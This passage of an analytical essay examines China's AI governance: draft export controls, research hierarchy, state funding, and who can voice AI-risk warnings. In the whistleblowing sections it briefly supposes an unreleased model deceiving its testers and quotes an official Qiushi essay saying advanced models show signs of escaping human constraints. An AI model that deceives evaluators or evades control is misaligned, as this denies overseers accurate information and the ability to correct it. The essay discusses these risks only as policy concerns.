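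The draft that the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October was milder. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, the outright bans cover narrow categories, such as software that automatically writes malicious code for attacks on critical systems, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of Chinese data.

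For advanced models in general, the draft would require a licence to export "core technology". This includes the weights, the source code and the design, as well as methods of training and running the model more efficiently. A model falls under the rule if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

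ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four had passed the size threshold, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. More will pass it, since Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The top-ten condition is the vaguest, because the draft names no ranking body and a model could qualify on a single narrow measure.

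A company's obligations would depend on how the technology leaves China. The commerce ministry set out the main cases in answers published by the Hong Kong news service etnet as *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術，確保AI處於人類控制之下* (2026).

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through an app, website or API | No export licence |
| Releases it openly | Automatic licence |
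| Installs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| Gives the weights privately to a foreign company | Ordinary licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | Exempt |

DeepSeek could therefore keep publishing its models, and foreigners could keep using Kimi over the internet. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* summed up the controls as "not the end of open weight". *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, likewise says that approval for open releases would be practically immediate.

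Even an automatic licence would involve telling the government about a release, though, and officials could later slow approval or attach conditions. According to ChinaTalk, companies have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final, because technology that is already public would be exempt. Kotasthane and colleagues expect China to begin restricting its best models around late 2028, perhaps by delaying their release abroad. Their forecast concerns how Beijing's interests will change, and the October draft neither confirms it nor rules it out.

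The list was still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), but one part already applies. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before they sell or license any of the listed technologies abroad or let a foreign owner take control of them.

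The export list also affects travel, because breaching export rules is one of the grounds for an exit ban. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether remote access, a portable device or even a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology. Once the list is final, an engineer who explains an unpublished training method to a foreign friend might be breaking the law. Engineers could discuss published methods freely, so cautious researchers have a reason either to publish their work or to say nothing about it.

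### American restrictions

The United States also limits the movement of researchers and technology. A 2020 presidential proclamation barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military-industrial programmes. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It later lifted the order, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*. China's threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches the one in an export rule that Washington issued in January 2025 and withdrew that May.

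American laboratories are also currently more secretive than Chinese ones about their best technology. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private, while DeepSeek releases the weights of its models, so researchers in either country can study the internals of a DeepSeek model but not of Claude.

China is much less open about people. American visa rules mainly govern which foreigners may enter, and American companies protect their secrets with contracts and lawsuits. An American engineer who takes a job in London needs a British visa but normally doesn't need the US government's permission to leave, while a DeepSeek engineer on the Chinese government's list would need official approval even for a holiday there.

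## State and academic hierarchy in directing AI research

Researchers who stay in China still depend on Party officials and senior academics, who control much of the money, posts and computing power. Their control could discourage original work, but they could also give useful projects resources that private investors would not provide.

### How hierarchy could slow research

Suppose a young university researcher doubts a method that the department's leading professor built a career on. The professor recommends applicants for grants and influences promotions. The researcher could apply for a grant to test a rival method, but proposing a small improvement to the professor's method is safer. If most junior researchers make the safer choice, then even without a ban, the field tries fewer ideas.

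Bad news may also fail to reach the top. A laboratory head whose next appointment depends on meeting a target has a reason to tell the ministry that the project is going well, and ministry officials have the same reason when they report to their superiors. Leaders may then keep funding work that their subordinates know has failed. Progress is harder to exaggerate for released language models, which anyone can test against rivals, than for projects that outsiders can't check.

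*China's AI Paradox*, an opinion piece in The Daily Economy, argues that habits of obedience spread, so that a researcher who learns to avoid political risks will eventually avoid intellectual ones too. Its evidence is that transformers, diffusion models (the usual design for image generators) and deep reinforcement learning all originated outside China. Guo and Xu add that major international AI awards have rarely, if ever, gone to researchers for breakthroughs made at Chinese institutions.

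Both observations fit other explanations equally well. China rebuilt its universities almost from nothing after 1976, and prizes often reward work that is decades old. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, instead blames the market, where price wars among Chinese AI companies reward cheap products and quick releases and leave little for long-term research.

### Favouritism in the science academies

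Favouritism is easier to measure than deference, because a junior researcher who keeps quiet leaves no record. *Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science* (Fisman, Shi and colleagues, 2017) examined elections to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering between 2001 and 2013. Fellows of these academies greatly influence research funding, and the science ministry often requires their recommendation for its largest grants.

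The researchers collected data on 3,349 candidates and found the birthplaces of 2,583. They checked whether each candidate came from the same city as anyone on the committee running the election in their field. Shared hometowns are a common basis for exchanging favours in China. Fellows first vote by mail to remove weak candidates, then meet in person to choose among the rest.

| | Same hometown as a committee member | No such tie |
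|---|---|---|
| Passed the postal stage | 38.8% | 40.6% |
| Elected, among those who passed | 49.4% | 32.2% |
| Elected, among all candidates | 19.6% | 13.7% |

After allowing for other differences between candidates, Fisman and colleagues estimated that a hometown tie raised the chance of election by 39%. The whole advantage came from the meeting, where lobbying is easiest and a candidate's publication record no longer predicted success. Ties to ordinary fellows or to committees in other fields made no difference, though they should have helped too if some cities simply produced better scientists.

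The elections mattered for research because they gave the winners power. Election more than doubled a scientist's chance of becoming a dean or university president, and the scientist's employer received about $9.5 million more a year in government funding. Yet the fellows with hometown ties were only half as likely as other fellows to have written a paper with at least 100 citations. Fisman and colleagues could not measure how much research suffered as a result.

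This is good evidence that connections distorted Chinese science, but weaker evidence that dictatorship was the cause. The advantage almost disappeared in 2007, when the academies raised the share of votes needed for election from half to two-thirds and began publishing lists of nominees. If those changes were the cause, a one-party state can reduce favouritism without loosening its political control. Bao and Huang (2024), in *Gender specific favoritism in science*, also found that some social ties helped candidates in the academies' elections. But democracies have similar problems. Fisman and colleagues cite research showing that ties to evaluators help applicants for medical research grants in the United States and for academic promotion in Spain.

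Scientists who criticise the system may be punished for it, though the one suggestive case is ambiguous. In 2010 two prominent scientists, Yigong Shi and Yi Rao, wrote in *Science* that many Chinese researchers spent too much time building connections. Neither was elected to the Chinese Academy of Sciences the following year. That could have been retaliation, but only about 7% of candidates are elected on their first attempt.

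### Inside DeepSeek and other private firms

DeepSeek had little connection to this system when it began. Lin writes that the company at first avoided both state money and outside investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that its researchers, many of them young, choose their own projects, and that the company adds people and computing power once an idea shows promise. One of its best-known methods, which reduces the memory a model needs while answering, reportedly grew out of a young researcher's personal interest. Founders like to make their companies sound attractive to recruits, so this account is weaker evidence than a record of whose ideas DeepSeek funded or rejected.

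Competition for staff also weakens hierarchy, because an engineer whose manager ignores a good idea can take it to a competitor. ByteDance, Tencent and others recruit their rivals' researchers with offers worth millions, and according to Lin the leading laboratories are all within a two-hour flight of one another. An academic has fewer alternatives if the same small group of fellows advises on grants across the country.

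China's leading language models come mainly from private companies. The RAND report *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) describes this as deliberate. Beijing reserves energy, telecoms and heavy industry largely for state-owned companies and leaves fast-moving fields such as AI and drones to private ones. State-owned companies are also less efficient, with a return on assets in manufacturing nearly 9 percentage points below that of private firms.

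Private companies dominate AI research in the United States too, because training a leading model costs more than a university can afford. Their dominance in China therefore does not prove that good research has to escape the state and academic hierarchy. Chinese companies also depend on the country's universities, which, whatever their faults, have trained enough good engineers for several leading laboratories. DeepSeek's workforce comes largely from these universities, and Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua.

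The state also has some influence over private firms. About half had a party organisation by 2018, and the state holds small stakes in some that give it influence over their decisions. DeepSeek became successful without state money, but by June 2026 it was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion from investors led by the state-backed National AI Fund. Lin attributes this more to a shortage of computing power, which state-backed investors can help relieve, than to any wish to please the government. Whatever the motive, the deal could give the government influence over DeepSeek.

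### The crackdown on technology firms

In October 2020, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. The authorities soon halted the $37 billion public share offering of Ant Group, a payments company Ma also founded. Over the next two years, regulators fined Alibaba 18 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for exclusive dealing, the delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan for coercive contracts, and the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan for breaking data laws. State bodies also acquired board seats at some technology companies, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

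DiPippo and colleagues think some of these cases dealt with real abuses of market power. Stopping a dominant company from imposing exclusive contracts can help start-ups. But founders learned from the sequence of events that a critical speech could cost them a fortune, whatever the legal merits of the case that followed.

Investment fell afterwards, but it is hard to say how much the crackdown contributed. Economic growth dropped from 8.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and foreign investment turned negative in 2023. Over the same period, China went through lengthy Covid lockdowns and a property crash, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. A convincing estimate would have to compare the kinds of companies regulators targeted with similar ones they left alone.

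The crackdown's effect on founders is just as uncertain. Liang started DeepSeek in 2023, the same year Moonshot was founded, so the crackdown evidently did not deter everyone. People who chose not to start a company, or started one abroad, are much harder to count. The government also changed course after ChatGPT appeared, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping gave Liang a prominent seat at a meeting with business leaders.

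The crackdown may also show the danger of leaders hearing mostly good news. Carnegie reports that many in the party believed by then that China had matched or even overtaken the United States in important areas of AI, partly because Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition. They therefore thought strict control would do little harm to technology. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed that they were wrong about language models. Subordinates may have told leaders what they wanted to hear, although ChatGPT also surprised many well-informed people in other countries.

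### The order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus that December for $2 billion.

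In April 2026, China's economic planning agency, the NDRC, ordered Meta and Manus to cancel the deal. Lin writes that Beijing had never before used its security review of foreign investment to undo a completed purchase. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported that Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June. In August, Manus told some users that it would delete any data they had created since the sale. The founders were back in charge by September, but ownership was still unsettled. *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) mentions discussions about making Tencent the largest shareholder.

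*Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) reports that the order alarmed founders and investors who had hoped moving to Singapore would put them beyond the reach of both Beijing and Washington. The order also reduces what a Chinese start-up is worth to investors. Venture capitalists expect most of their companies to fail and rely on a few very profitable sales or stock market listings. If Beijing can cancel a sale to an American buyer months after it closes, investors can be certain only that sales to Chinese buyers will be allowed, and those buyers can offer less.

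Some founders may respond by staying in China and taking Chinese money, as Beijing presumably wants. Others may leave before writing any code there. It is too early to tell which response is more common. So far there is evidence of alarm, but no measured fall in investment or in the number of new companies.

### How repression helped facial recognition

Political control can also speed up AI development. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that Chinese police forces bought facial recognition to suppress unrest, and that the companies that supplied it then produced more software, including products for ordinary businesses.

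The researchers combined records of 9,267 protests and other signs of unrest reported in the news between 2014 and 2020, of almost 3 million government purchases, and of the software that 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms had registered with the industry ministry. Censorship could have hidden some protests from the news database, but the database's counts were very similar to those from Radio Free Asia.

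Beraja and colleagues first showed that protests in a city led the local police to buy more facial recognition in the following quarter. A booming city might have both more protests and more money for technology, so they also used the weather to predict unrest and found much the same result. Rain, for example, may keep protesters at home, but it does not otherwise affect how much software the police buy.

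The technology also seemed to curb unrest. Weather that normally encourages protest led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought a lot of AI than elsewhere. AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect.

The researchers compared each supplier's output before and after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest. Within two years, suppliers had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49%. Their output had not been rising unusually fast beforehand, so the police had probably not just picked firms that were already growing. The firms also became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large effect given that only about 1% of firms with such contracts exported at all.

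Government data is a likely reason for the increase. A facial recognition program learns from many pictures of the same people in different light and from different angles, and the police have vast numbers of such pictures. One police contract in Heilongjiang province required a system covering at least 30 million people. A supplier that improves its software with this data can use the improvements in products for shops or banks. After winning police contracts, firms also produced more software for storing and managing large amounts of data, which fits this explanation. But the contracts also brought in money, and the study could not fully separate its effect from that of the data.

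Beraja and colleagues tested whether police work had a special effect by comparing these firms with others whose first contracts came from other public bodies in places with as much unrest. The police suppliers produced about 10 more products over two years. After adjusting for the size of the firm and the contract, the difference was about 4, which could have been due to chance. But it was statistically significant when the researchers used the weather to predict unrest, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

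The study measured new products, most of which were small improvements. Beraja and colleagues looked only at facial recognition, and they do not claim that repression is the main source of Chinese AI innovation. Rival firms without contracts did not seem to be harmed, but the study could not show whether money and talent moved away from other kinds of AI. That may have happened, since China was doing well in facial recognition when ChatGPT took its leaders by surprise.

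Language models may not benefit in the same way, for several reasons. The police have a near-monopoly on identity photographs and street video, but not on the books, web pages and computer code that language models learn from. Consumers and businesses are the main customers for chatbots, so police purchases would matter less. Chatbots, unlike camera systems, can also embarrass the party by answering a question about Tiananmen. The state's desire for control, which created demand for facial recognition, has therefore led it to test chatbots and make them refuse some questions. The argument is stronger for specialised products that need official records, such as the medical AI trained on hospital data.

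### State money and idle data centres

Governments can also help AI firms directly, with money and computing power. RAND concluded in 2025 that industrial policy would probably speed up China's AI progress, mostly by adding talent and capital to an already strong industry. Carnegie notes that state venture funds also invest in inland regions where private investors are scarce. A Harvard Kennedy School commentary argues that state support helps most in spreading AI through the economy. Local governments pass on central guidance, state investors back companies that build applications, and large manufacturers try out robots and AI agents in their factories.

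State funding for AI is modest compared with private spending. The state's $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups is less than a sixth of the $53 billion that Alibaba alone plans to invest over three years. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. State money matters more to small companies that could not otherwise afford computing power.

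That makes the waste of chips especially harmful. RAND criticises the inefficient allocation of AI chips to companies, at a time when developers such as ByteDance and Baidu were complaining that they had too few. Part of the problem is that developers wanted chips to use, while officials wanted to meet growth targets, and a new data centre counts towards those targets even if nobody uses it. Local governments under pressure to meet the targets borrowed money to hoard chips and build data centres, many of which then stood idle, according to The Daily Star's *China backseat driving risks sending AI off course*.

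Private investors also took part, so the state was not solely to blame. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* describes hundreds of new data centres built with public and private money in 2023 and 2024, some of them out of date before they were fully running. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* points to rivalry between local governments under a national plan to move computing to the west of the country, where power is cheap. Training a large model requires thousands of good chips with fast connections between them. Smaller groups of older chips spread across several provinces are a poor substitute, even if the official totals look impressive.

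Studies of other industries suggest that the state is not good at choosing which companies to support. DiPippo and colleagues cite research showing that more productive Chinese firms were less likely to receive subsidies, and that productivity often stagnated or fell in those that received them. They also cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that industrial policy had lowered productivity across the economy by about 1.2%. Neither finding is specific to AI, where fast growth and strong private competition may make mistakes less harmful.

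Some duplication may be useful. More than thirty provincial governments back their own AI companies, and Anhui openly gives competition with other regions as a reason in its plan. When nobody knows which approach will succeed, thirty governments backing different approaches may find a good one that a single ministry would have missed. Beijing now wants to stop provinces from copying one another's projects. DiPippo and colleagues warn that centralisation under Xi has made local officials more obedient but less willing to experiment, at a measurable cost to the economy.

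Central direction has also added to the chip shortage. Lin reports that Beijing has stopped Chinese companies from buying some advanced American chips that they could have bought legally, to create demand for Huawei's. In mid-2025, RAND counted fewer than ten models trained on Huawei hardware, so the policy pushed developers to give up proven chips for ones that few of them had used. It could prove worthwhile if the extra orders help Huawei catch up and American controls become stricter. Until then, laboratories already short of computing power have less than they could have bought.

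## Who can warn about AI risks in public

The officials and executives who direct AI research often learn of problems after other people do. An engineer may see an unreleased model deceive its testers, or an economist may find that companies are cutting jobs faster than new ones appear. Their warnings help only if they reach someone who can act on them, believes them, and has a reason to respond.

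Suppose the engineer tells a manager who would miss a target if the release were delayed, and the manager decides to go ahead. The engineer can then go to a regulator, a journalist or a court, or ask colleagues to sign a public letter. These routes involve people who don't depend on the company's success, but they are riskier for the engineer. In China, someone complaining alone has several partly open routes, but people who try to act together have very few.

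### Regulators, reporters, courts and unions

The Interim Measures give chatbot users the right to report a service that breaks the rules. Officials know how to handle a complaint about forbidden output, but a report that a model had misled its testers would fit less easily into a system designed mainly to control content.

Journalists have sometimes changed policy. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described delivery drivers whose apps set such tight deadlines that they had to break traffic rules. Readers were outraged, and state media joined in criticising the platforms. Stephen G. writes in *China on AI Job Loss* that two new sets of rules followed the next summer. One made the platforms loosen their deadlines, and the other made companies file details of their recommendation algorithms. The CAC later extended the filing requirement to chatbots. The reporters had blamed private companies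 for harm that anyone could see on the street, and an article blaming a ministry would have been much riskier to publish.

Workers can also bring individual claims. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, a technology company had dismissed an employee because AI could do the job. The arbitrator ruled the dismissal unlawful, since adopting AI was the company's own choice, and awarded the employee 791,815 yuan (about $114,000). State media praised the decision, but users of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, pointed out that few people go to arbitration, partly because a record of it could put off future employers. Arbitration also compensates people for losses they have already suffered, so it is little use to someone who thinks a model will be dangerous in the future.

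Unions are the weakest route for public warnings about AI. China has about 300 million union members, but every legal union belongs to a single state-run federation, as ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* explains. The federation's company branches often act more like personnel departments than workers' representatives. When workers in Shenzhen tried to organise independently in 2018, the authorities jailed some of those involved. The federation also has to support the party's policy of spreading AI through the economy, so it is unlikely to lead a campaign against job losses.

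### A doctor's warning in Wuhan

The best-known case of a blocked warning in China concerns COVID-19 rather than AI. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private chat group that seven patients linked to a local market had an illness resembling SARS. Screenshots spread online, and on 3 January the police made Li sign a reprimand for making false comments. China's health authorities did not confirm until 20 January that the new coronavirus spread between people. Li caught the virus and died on 7 February. In March, after widespread public anger, the Wuhan police withdrew the reprimand and apologised.

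The police discouraged other doctors from speaking and left the public less able to take precautions. They did not keep the news from the state, since health officials in Wuhan already knew about the cluster of cases when Li wrote the message. No one can say how much earlier the government would have acted if Li had been free to speak.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Li described sick people whom other doctors could examine, whereas a warning about losing control of AI is usually a forecast that experts dispute. Local officials in Wuhan had a reason to hide an outbreak from Beijing, but China's national leaders discuss the dangers of AI themselves. Evidence about AI can also be harder to obtain, because a fault in an unreleased model may be visible only to the company's staff, while infected patients soon turned up at other hospitals. Outsiders can test the model once the company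 publishes its weights.

### Open warnings about jobs

Chinese experts speak freely about AI causing unemployment, though the subject could easily become political. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, a DeepSeek representative predicted that AI would eventually replace most human jobs and "shake society to its core". The speaker wanted AI companies to tell the public which jobs were likely to disappear first. The message was unusually blunt for a state-backed conference, especially from a company that the government celebrates.

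Economists have been almost as direct. Sinification, a newsletter that translates Chinese policy debates, found them nearly unanimous that AI would hurt employment in the short term. Huang Yiping of Peking University warned of a vicious cycle in which wages fall, people spend less, and struggling companies replace more workers with AI. Zhou Tianyong, formerly a researcher at the party's training school, asked who would buy the goods that machines produced.

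The party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has also published evidence of public anxiety. According to ChinaTalk, it reported in 2025 that 71.59% of the young people it surveyed were worried about finding good jobs and about AI's effect on employment. The question combined the two worries, so the figure does not measure worry about AI alone.

These warnings may have had some effect. In October 2026 the State Council told local governments to be prudent about how widely and quickly they introduced AI in labour-intensive industries. Sinification describes such a clear call for slower adoption from such a senior body as new. The economists had publicly argued for caution, but leaders already had a strong reason to worry about unemployment. The official jobless rate for people aged 16 to 24 who were not in school had reached 18.9% in August 2025.

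### Open warnings about catastrophe

Prominent Chinese scientists have also publicly warned of much worse outcomes. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal *Science*, warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its co-authors include Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as Zhang Yaqin and Xue Lan, both of Tsinghua University. Tsinghua put a full Chinese translation on its website, so the warning was not only for foreign readers.

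Yi Zeng, head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, wrote in September 2026 that the danger of human extinction was "growing by the day", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Company leaders are also saying more in public. Tsinghua University's centre for international security, CISS, reports that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie have both publicly discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most kinds of work, and the need to evaluate its safety.

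State media carry warnings about AI risks in both Chinese and English, but English articles are weak evidence of what people in China are allowed to read. A May 2026 Global Times editorial, *Make AI governance a new 'intersection' for global cooperation*, described the threat of AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure as "not alarmist talk". *Humanity's Fate Can't Be Entrusted to Algorithms* (2025) appeared on the English site of Caixin, a Chinese business publisher. A Chinese-language Xinhua report from July 2026 is better evidence. It covered security flaws in a popular AI agent, the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI could turn on its creators.

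None of these warnings accuses a named Chinese company or official of hiding a danger, and most present AI as a problem for all countries to solve together. Chinese experts quoted in Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue*, for example, argued that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and that only China and the United States could lead the response. Such arguments support Beijing's diplomacy, so they show that experts can discuss catastrophic risk in public, but not that an engineer could safely publish an accusation against an employer.

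### The *Qiushi* essay

The most authoritative warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, published under the byline Qing Yuan, said that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival.

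Matt Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). The post notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The translation is also in some doubt, because the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

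The warning is one sentence in a long essay. It follows passages on faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Much of the rest concerns the gap between rich and poor countries and the harm done by unilateral export controls. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the sentence word for word on 27 November, in a shorter article about the challenges of governing AI, which suggests that editors did not regret publishing it.

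The essay's remedies rely almost entirely on governments and technical systems. The author recommends better tools for detecting risks, early warning and emergency response, and limits that AI developers must not cross, but does not propose slowing development. The author sensibly complains that countries' conflicting rules on reporting software flaws delayed the response to faults in widely used open-source models in 2026, but offers no proposal for helping employees, journalists or the public raise an alarm within a country.

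### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then called for slower development. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, repeated Coxon's warning and urged China and the United States to agree on binding limits. Hong Kong has its own media, so the editorial is weak evidence of what mainland editors could print.

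Beijing's response was hostile. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* accepted that the risks were real but accused American companies of using them to keep out competitors, and politicians in Washington of using them to justify tighter chip controls. The article called for joint rules instead.

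China had reason to be suspicious. CBS News reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies so that they would have room to slow down. To China, this could look like a plan to keep it behind. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese experts also ask why the United States should lead the discussion when it lacks a basic federal law on AI.

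Whatever its motive, this response makes it harder for Chinese engineers to argue that laboratories should slow down because AI might escape human control. They can warn about the risk itself, because Xi Jinping has said much the same, but the foreign ministry has linked calls for a slowdown to American hostility. jacquesthibs found that Chinese company leaders do talk openly about AI that improves itself, but often as a goal. Z.ai, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

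### A post that disappeared

Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, wrote a post titled "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour" after Washington tightened its restrictions on chips and cloud computing in November 2026. The post circulated widely in the industry before someone took it down, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. AFP did not report who removed it or why, so censors, the platform or Chen could have taken it down.

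If censors did remove the post, its pessimism is a plausible reason. Chen was warning that Chinese laboratories could fall behind, not that AI was unsafe, and that warning reflects badly on the government's technology policy and might worry investors. But the government was evidently not keeping the chip shortage itself secret. Chen afterwards told AFP, under the same name, that the American measures amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term, and executives from Tencent and Alibaba were telling investors that Chinese laboratories would have to rely more on domestic chips.

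Chen had tested what censors would allow before. Early in 2026, Chen wrote a satire in which AI causes an economic crisis in 2028, but Chinese civil servants keep their jobs because they hold their meetings over tea and nobody records them. The satire went viral, and Chen discussed it with ChinaTalk. One missing post can't show what censors prohibit or how often they remove commentary on AI. That would require a systematic study like King and colleagues'.

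### Employees who act together

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Such a letter protects its signatories to some extent, because a company can dismiss one critic more easily than several hundred. It also shows outsiders that a worry is common among people who know the technology. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, soon took up the idea in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which urged the US and Chinese governments to discuss it at their September talks.

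The nearest documented Chinese parallel is that famous professors like Yao and Xue have signed international statements. They were speaking for themselves, which is very different from hundreds of engineers jointly pressuring their employers and government. It is unclear whether staff at Chinese laboratories have tried anything similar, since a petition that managers stopped internally would leave little public trace.

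Chinese engineers have good reasons not to write an employee letter warning about AI risks. It would be a form of collective organising, which censors have treated as more threatening than complaint, and it would ask the government to adopt an idea that it has rejected. But fear is only one possible explanation for their silence. They may worry less about catastrophe than American engineers do. In jacquesthibs's impression, Chinese companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously, but not yet AI far beyond human ability. Engineers who hold that view would have little reason to sign such a letter, even in a free country.

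### Reporting a danger inside the company

Engineers who do not want to go public need a safe way to report problems to their employer. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks, compared the whistleblowing policies of nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It checked 29 features, such as whether staff could report anonymously, whether the policy banned retaliation and whether it covered breaches of the company's own safety commitments. It then calculated an average score out of 10.

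| Company | Home country | Full policy published | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Yes | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom | No | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | United States | Yes | 5.4 |
| Meta | United States | No | 4.7 |
| xAI | United States | No | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | No | 0.5 |
| Mistral | France | No | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | China | No | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | China | No | 0.0 |

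The three Chinese companies were at or near the bottom, but so were xAI and Mistral, so political control can't be the only reason for a poor score. Scores also depended on disclosure, because the institute gave no points for features it had no information about. It accepted answers to a private survey as well as published documents. Google DeepMind came second without publishing a full policy, largely because it described its rules in the survey. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not return the survey, and Z.ai skipped the questions about whistleblowing. A zero therefore means the institute found nothing to assess, and DeepSeek could have a good internal policy that no outsider has seen.

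Alibaba earned its half point for a code of ethics that tells staff to report violations to a compliance officer and promises no retaliation. The company's best-known case suggests that staff should not rely on that promise. In 2021 an employee surnamed Zhou accused a manager and a client of sexual assault, but Alibaba did not act on the internal complaints. Zhou then posted the accusation on the company's internal network, and it spread across Chinese social media. Alibaba dismissed the manager. That November it also dismissed Zhou, saying Zhou had spread false information and damaged the company's reputation. It dismissed ten other employees for publicising the case.

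Going public worked after Zhou's internal complaint had failed, but Zhou lost their job over it. The case had nothing to do with AI safety, and employees in many countries have had similar experiences. But colleagues who followed it would have learned that the company punished both the person who made an accusation and the people who shared it.

In the United States too, a company can have a written policy and still retaliate against critics. Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the company, against Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting her memoir about the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The institute's reviewers criticised Meta for this and for suppressing dissent in other cases. They also found that the records of OpenAI and Google DeepMind fell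 short of their policies.

The institute found no public record of whistleblowers, retaliation or leaks at DeepSeek or Z.ai up to June 2026. Staff may have had nothing serious to report, or managers may have handled complaints well. Staff may also have been too afraid to speak, or censors may have removed what they wrote. The lack of scandals is therefore very poor evidence of a healthy safety culture. At Meta, disputes are at least visible enough for outsiders to criticise.

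American engineers also have some protection that does not depend on their employer. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, forbids retaliation against certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. A Chinese engineer who described an unpublished technical fault to a foreign journalist or researcher might also breach the draft export rules.

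### Whether private advice is enough

Some limits on public warnings would matter less if Chinese leaders heard the important warnings in private. They could then act without waiting for newspapers, elections or petitions, and perhaps faster than a government that has to win a public argument first.

There is good evidence that experts have access to policy discussions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how some of the country's most influential AI specialists built the China AI Safety and Development Association. Stephen G. cites Sheehan's finding that scholars, scientists and company lobbyists have had fairly wide room to debate AI rules, partly because the field is new and no ministry has yet established firm control of it. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker said that groups within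 China were raising the issue of AI safety and getting some attention from the leadership.

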